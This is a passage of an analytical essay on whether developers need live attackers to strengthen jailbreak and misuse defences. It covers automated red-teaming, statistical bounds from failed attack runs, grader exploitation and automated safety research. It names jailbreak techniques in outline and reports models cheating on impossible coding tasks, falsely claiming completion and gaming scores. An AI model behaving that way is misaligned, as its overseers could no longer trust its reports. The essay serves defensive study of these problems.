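1. Real attackers find weaknesses that automated attackers miss.
2. More computing power and training won't close that gap.
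3. Deployment reveals attackers' aims, resources and combinations of tools, which no simulation contains.
4. Without that information, developers can't make their defences good enough.

The first two premises are about skill at breaking a defence, while the last two are about knowing who wants to break it and why. The last two could be true even if the first two were false. For example, a program might find every way to get recipes out of the bakery's chatbot without the baker ever learning that burglars were asking it when the last employee goes home.

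### What automated attackers miss

The first premise seemed sound in October 2025, when Nasr and colleagues wrote that expert humans still routinely broke leading models and defences where existing automated attacks had failed. A year later, Anthropic's automated attacker matched or beat the best bounty submission in all 24 comparisons on biological questions. The bounty hunters had spent fairly little time on the task, but a developer can no longer assume that people are better at breaking classifiers.

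A weaker version of the premise is still true, since people in Anthropic's comparison tried some types of strategy that the program didn't. But any two attackers will each miss some of what the other finds, so the argument holds only if the misses matter. Most of the strategies that only people tried worked less well.

The evidence also doesn't quite fit the premise. Nearly all of it comes from contestants, bounty hunters and hired experts, who attack with permission. If they find jailbreaks that programs miss, a developer can pay more of them, so their success doesn't show that anyone needs criminals. Supporting the premise as stated would require a case where real adversaries got past a safeguard in a way that both programs and invited people had missed. Red-teamers already knew about the false pretexts and split tasks described in the published threat reports.

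As for the second premise, training stronger attackers has worked so far. OpenAI spent six months training a series of them with increasing computing power, and has used them in training each production model since GPT-5.3. As it increased the computing power, it found new attacks that broke existing models.

But each of these attackers searches only within a scenario that someone has set up. A program that practises a million conversations with the bakery's chatbot will become very good at attacking it through conversation. If the real chatbot also emails draft recipes to suppliers, and the scenario doesn't include email, the program will never find a leak through those emails. Anthropic's first bounty revealed a fault of roughly this kind in the software around the classifiers.

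A developer could also have a model invent the scenarios, but then someone has to check its choices. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, explains why that is difficult: automated red-teaming looks like a well-defined task but involves many judgement calls, such as which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the target did. More computing power will produce more answers to these questions, but it won't show which are right. So the second premise seems wrong about searching a given scenario but may be right about choosing which scenarios to search.

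### Attackers who use AI too

Both premises weaken once real attackers use AI. A criminal who uses a model to write and revise jailbreaks will mostly try what that model tends to suggest. A developer can run the same model with more computing power before releasing anything. The developer may also have a better attacking model than the criminal does. OpenAI, for example, keeps GPT-Red to itself.

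The resemblance is limited, partly because a criminal may use another company's model, or a modified open one, whereas GPT-Red practised against OpenAI's own. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems with shared weights, data and training methods are likely to make correlated mistakes. They are writing about AI systems that do safety research, but the concern also applies to red-teaming, because an attacker and a defender from the same family could both overlook a trick that a model trained elsewhere would find. Testing with several companies' models would reduce this problem, but a criminal and a developer could still use the same tool for different ends.

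Self-play is another reason to doubt the first two premises, since an attacker that trains against an improving defender can find attacks that nobody taught it. OpenAI's best example is fake chain-of-thought, the imitation reasoning that contestants were using at about the same time. This overlap makes the discovery more useful as a warning, even if it is less impressive as an invention, because a developer gains most from blocking attacks that people are about to find. OpenAI reports that the success rate of these attacks fell from about 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

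We can't infer from one example what share of next year's human attacks a program would find this year. Developers could measure that share by recording when human attackers and the program each first found a given class of attack.

### What 10,000 failures show

Suppose a developer runs an automated attacker 10,000 times and every attempt fails. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

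(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If 10,000 attempts all fail, the upper bound on the true success rate is 0.03%. If the rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no successes would be less than one in twenty.

Even so, the clean run can't rule out that the next run would very probably break the defence. At a success rate of 0.03%, another 10,000 attempts of the same kind would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.9997^10,000).

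Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, set a higher standard for biological misuse in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). He said that neither 99% nor even "one in 100,000 performance" would be enough. He didn't say what the 100,000 referred to, but if he meant attempts, a developer would need about 300,000 without a failure to support even that rate, which he considered too high.

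A program can make that many attempts, but the bound only covers attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. Suppose one in 100,000 of the program's attacks uses a certain trick, and the trick always works. The program's success rate is then 0.001%, and about 90% of the time it will make 10,000 attempts without a single success. Someone who has read about the trick on a forum will succeed every time against the same defence. If the program never uses the trick, even a billion failed attempts are no evidence that the defence would stop it.

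When an attacker adapts, the attempts are also no longer independent. Suppose the 10,000 attempts came from 20 sessions, and in each session a program made 500 attempts and learned from its failures. The developer has then seen 20 attackers fail, so *n* is 20, and the upper bound on the share of such attackers who would succeed is about 14% (the 3/*n* approximation gives 15%).

Even that bound covers only attackers who stop after 500 attempts. UK AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers used about 660,000 queries, and a tester who stopped it after 10,000 would probably have recorded no successful jailbreak. Nasr and colleagues therefore set no tight limit on an attacker's computing power, arguing that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of processors can beat it by running for a day.

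In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) account for how attackers adapt when they score a defence. They work at Lakera, a security company that runs Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. They collected 279,000 attacks from the game. They count sessions rather than single attempts, and each session ends when the attacker gets through or gives up. Their main measure is the share of attackers who never succeed.

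Pfister and colleagues also let the mix of attacks depend on the defence. When a developer changes a filter, attackers change what they try, so results against the old filter don't show how often attacks will succeed against the new one. They still assume that attackers act independently, which is false once somebody posts a working method and others copy it.

Live traffic contains the right attackers, but the developer can't calculate a bound from it without knowing how many attempts were hostile and how many successful attacks it missed.

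### Grading what the attacker gets

The figure of 10,000 failures also depends on how failure was judged. Another model usually judges an automated attacker's attempts, and the attacker gets better at whatever that model rewards.

Suppose the bakery's judge awards a point for each correct ingredient in a reply. The program may learn to make the chatbot list everything in the storeroom, which scores full marks for all ten recipes but doesn't tell anyone how to bake a cake. Longer training can make this worse, because the program has more chances to find replies that the judge overrates. OpenAI's 2024 attacker and the participants in Anthropic's first bounty both benefited from similar flaws in their graders.

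Nobody can safely test instructions for a weapon by following them, so developers use substitutes. They may compare an answer with one from an unrestricted model, which shows how much of the model's knowledge the answer revealed but not whether that knowledge was correct. They may also watch novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with the model's help. This gives better evidence of real usefulness but is far too slow to score every attempt in a training run.

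Human graders also have gaps in their expertise. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) explains that most expert red-teamers don't know enough about biological risk to judge how harmful an answer is, while most biologists have little experience of attacking models. OpenAI pairs red-teamers with biologists for its most sophisticated tests, but a training run would produce far more answers than such pairs could read.

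Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), argued in an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours that there is a general reason for optimism. For many tasks, including alignment research, evaluation is easier than generation, so people can check work they would struggle to produce. This principle applies poorly to dangerous answers, because a model can write a plausible set of instructions in a minute, but finding out whether they work could require a laboratory and breaking the law.

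Bowkis and colleagues add that when developers train a system to win a judge's approval, the mistakes that remain tend to be those the judge is least likely to notice. They cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished. A model told to break a very strong defence is in a similar position and may falsely report a jailbreak.

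Criminals can often grade a model's answer more reliably by using it, but the developer rarely sees the result. With a biological weapon, the only conclusive test would be a disastrous attack, so live attackers don't solve the grading problem where it is worst.

### What deployment reveals

The third premise is false if taken literally. A developer who knows that attackers get the hard part of a job from one model and the rest from another can write a test in which the attacker has two models. But simulations don't provide evidence about which of the many possible tests resemble what people actually do.

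Some of this evidence can come from elsewhere. OpenAI consulted specialists in bioweapons and bioterrorism about who might misuse its models and how. It acknowledges that its assessments can't definitively predict real misuse and that they rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a biological weapon. Watching real users might correct some of those assumptions. But very few people try to make such weapons, so a company could watch its traffic for years and learn little about those who do.

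In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, puts more weight on monitoring for misuse than on blocking it. He argues that someone serious about building a weapon won't give up because a model refuses, and may combine public information, help from other people and partial help from AI. A developer that detects such a person can intervene, and can also learn about new risks before they cause large-scale damage.

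Barak also points out that an attacker has to beat a refusal only once, but has to escape detection on every query. Suppose each query has an independent 1% chance of exposing its sender. Someone who needs 500 queries will go unnoticed less than 1% of the time (0.99^500). Someone who buys a finished jailbreak and asks three questions will go unnoticed 97% of the time. Developers therefore learn most from detection about attackers who work out their jailbreaks on the live system, and much less about the people who buy those jailbreaks.

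### When waiting for attacks is unacceptable

The fourth premise depends on how much harm a failure does. With fraud, a company can let some attacks through, see what the criminals did and repair the defence. People get hurt, but the losses are limited. The premise is plausible here because fraudsters keep changing their methods and the company has to keep up.

With biological weapons, a single successful attack could be catastrophic, so a defence can't depend on learning from successful attacks. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it isn't acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

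Even if waiting for real attacks is unacceptable, that doesn't mean simulated attacks are enough. If developers also can't make a defence good enough without information from real attacks, they shouldn't release a model that depends on that defence.

Developers can partly escape this dilemma because they can learn from attackers who fail. Blocked requests and false pretexts reveal something about what people want, and even someone who jailbreaks a model is still far from having a weapon. Companies can also try out safeguards on less dangerous models. OpenAI put early versions of its biological safeguards on models such as o3, which it judged to be below its "High" level of biological capability. It says the lessons from those deployments significantly improved its technical systems and helped it fix problems in its human review process.

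In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Ajeya Cotra, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compares this kind of learning to building up an immune system. He argues that if weaker models spread first, people can strengthen their defences as the problem grows, whereas they won't have had that practice if a barrier holds until a very strong model gets past it.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, doubts that the warnings will come in time. She asks what Narayanan would do if the first proper trial found that AI could already guide high school students through making smallpox. Narayanan hopes that earlier tests would prevent that surprise, and he would rather control the materials than pause AI development. But he accepts that strong enough evidence could justify some kind of pause if it would limit attackers' access.

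Narayanan's account fits misuse defences better when attackers with trivial aims behave like those with catastrophic ones. Developers can study people who want something trivial to learn how attackers disguise requests to get past a filter, but they may learn less about a patient expert who asks one technical question a month.

### Safety work without slow feedback

This disagreement stems from a broader one about whether the outside world limits how fast AI can improve. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades. One reason Narayanan gives Cotra is that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, where collecting experience is slow and mistakes can be expensive.

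Cotra thinks skills learned from games, code and other simulations might transfer to messier tasks. Narayanan agrees that strong transfer, or truly convincing simulations, would count against his view. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further and rejects the idea that AI progress has strict speed limits.

GPT-Red, an automated red-teamer, practised on a copy of the vending machine in OpenAI's office and then succeeded against the real one. This small test is some evidence that attacks practised on a copy can transfer to the real target, but somebody who knew the real machine had to make the copy.

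AI safety researchers have a similar disagreement about their own work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) worries that AI could greatly speed up work on more capable systems while safety work still depends on "slow, scarce humans". He thinks researchers should try extremely hard to automate safety work, despite the many ways this could fail.

Leike (2026) argues in *Alignment is not solved* that an automated alignment researcher is in sight, partly because several kinds of safety work now have measurable results. For example, he thinks automated red-teaming can measure progress on control, which means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it were untrustworthy. He also reports little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria for success, and says that aligning systems far more capable than people remains unsolved.

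Barak doubts that an "AI scientist" will solve safety. He expects powerful AI agents to be in wide use before such a scientist exists, so it would arrive too late to make them safe before they are deployed. It would also have to browse the web and install other people's software, which would give attackers ways to manipulate it. People would therefore have to make it robust to attack before trusting its work on robustness.

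Most sciences improve because researchers try ideas, see them fail and revise them. Bowkis and colleagues object that with advanced AI, an overoptimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. They are mainly concerned with AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals. Misuse defences are easier to correct, because bounty hunters and minor criminals expose many failures that do limited harm. Among kinds of misuse, the objection applies most directly to the rare cases that could kill large numbers of people.

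### Automated researchers with quick feedback

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, shows how much AI can do when feedback is quick and easy to check. They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 repair ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. Two of the ten were complying with jailbreaks and obeying prompt injections. Anthropic was involved in the study.

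Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one processor and receive a score. The score combined three to five benchmarks and fell to zero if any of them failed to improve. The agents never saw the test questions, and a method failed if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

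For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved results on another benchmark the agents didn't know about. The researchers then compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. People submitted ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours of work on average.

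The setup favoured the agents. The people couldn't see results and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method came from roughly 150 scored attempts. Choosing the highest of that many noisy scores also makes the chosen method look better than it is. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They also found that giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve the agents' performance.

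The agents sometimes cheated, as the grading problem would suggest. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by luck. Others made training data that imitated a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan, but none of those attempts reached the top three.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

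These results count against the fourth premise for repair, which is one part of a defender's work. AI agents can find good repairs in days without a live attacker, provided someone has already turned the weakness into a test. For jailbreaks, the agents' benchmarks covered three known methods: adding an adversarial string to a request, asking the model to play a role, and rewording the request. The researchers checked the repairs on another benchmark, on larger models, and in conversations of up to five turns with an AI auditor. A person with several days to study the repaired model would be a harder test.

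Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can't work on a failure that has no benchmark. They suggest building a system that could turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. For misuse, those examples could come from a bounty hunter, an automated attacker or a criminal the developer had caught. Chen and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict the failures of the next generation of AI from those of earlier generations. If such a model could also predict misuse, it would weaken the case for live attackers more than a better jailbreaking program would, because developers could prepare for some attacks before anyone had tried them.
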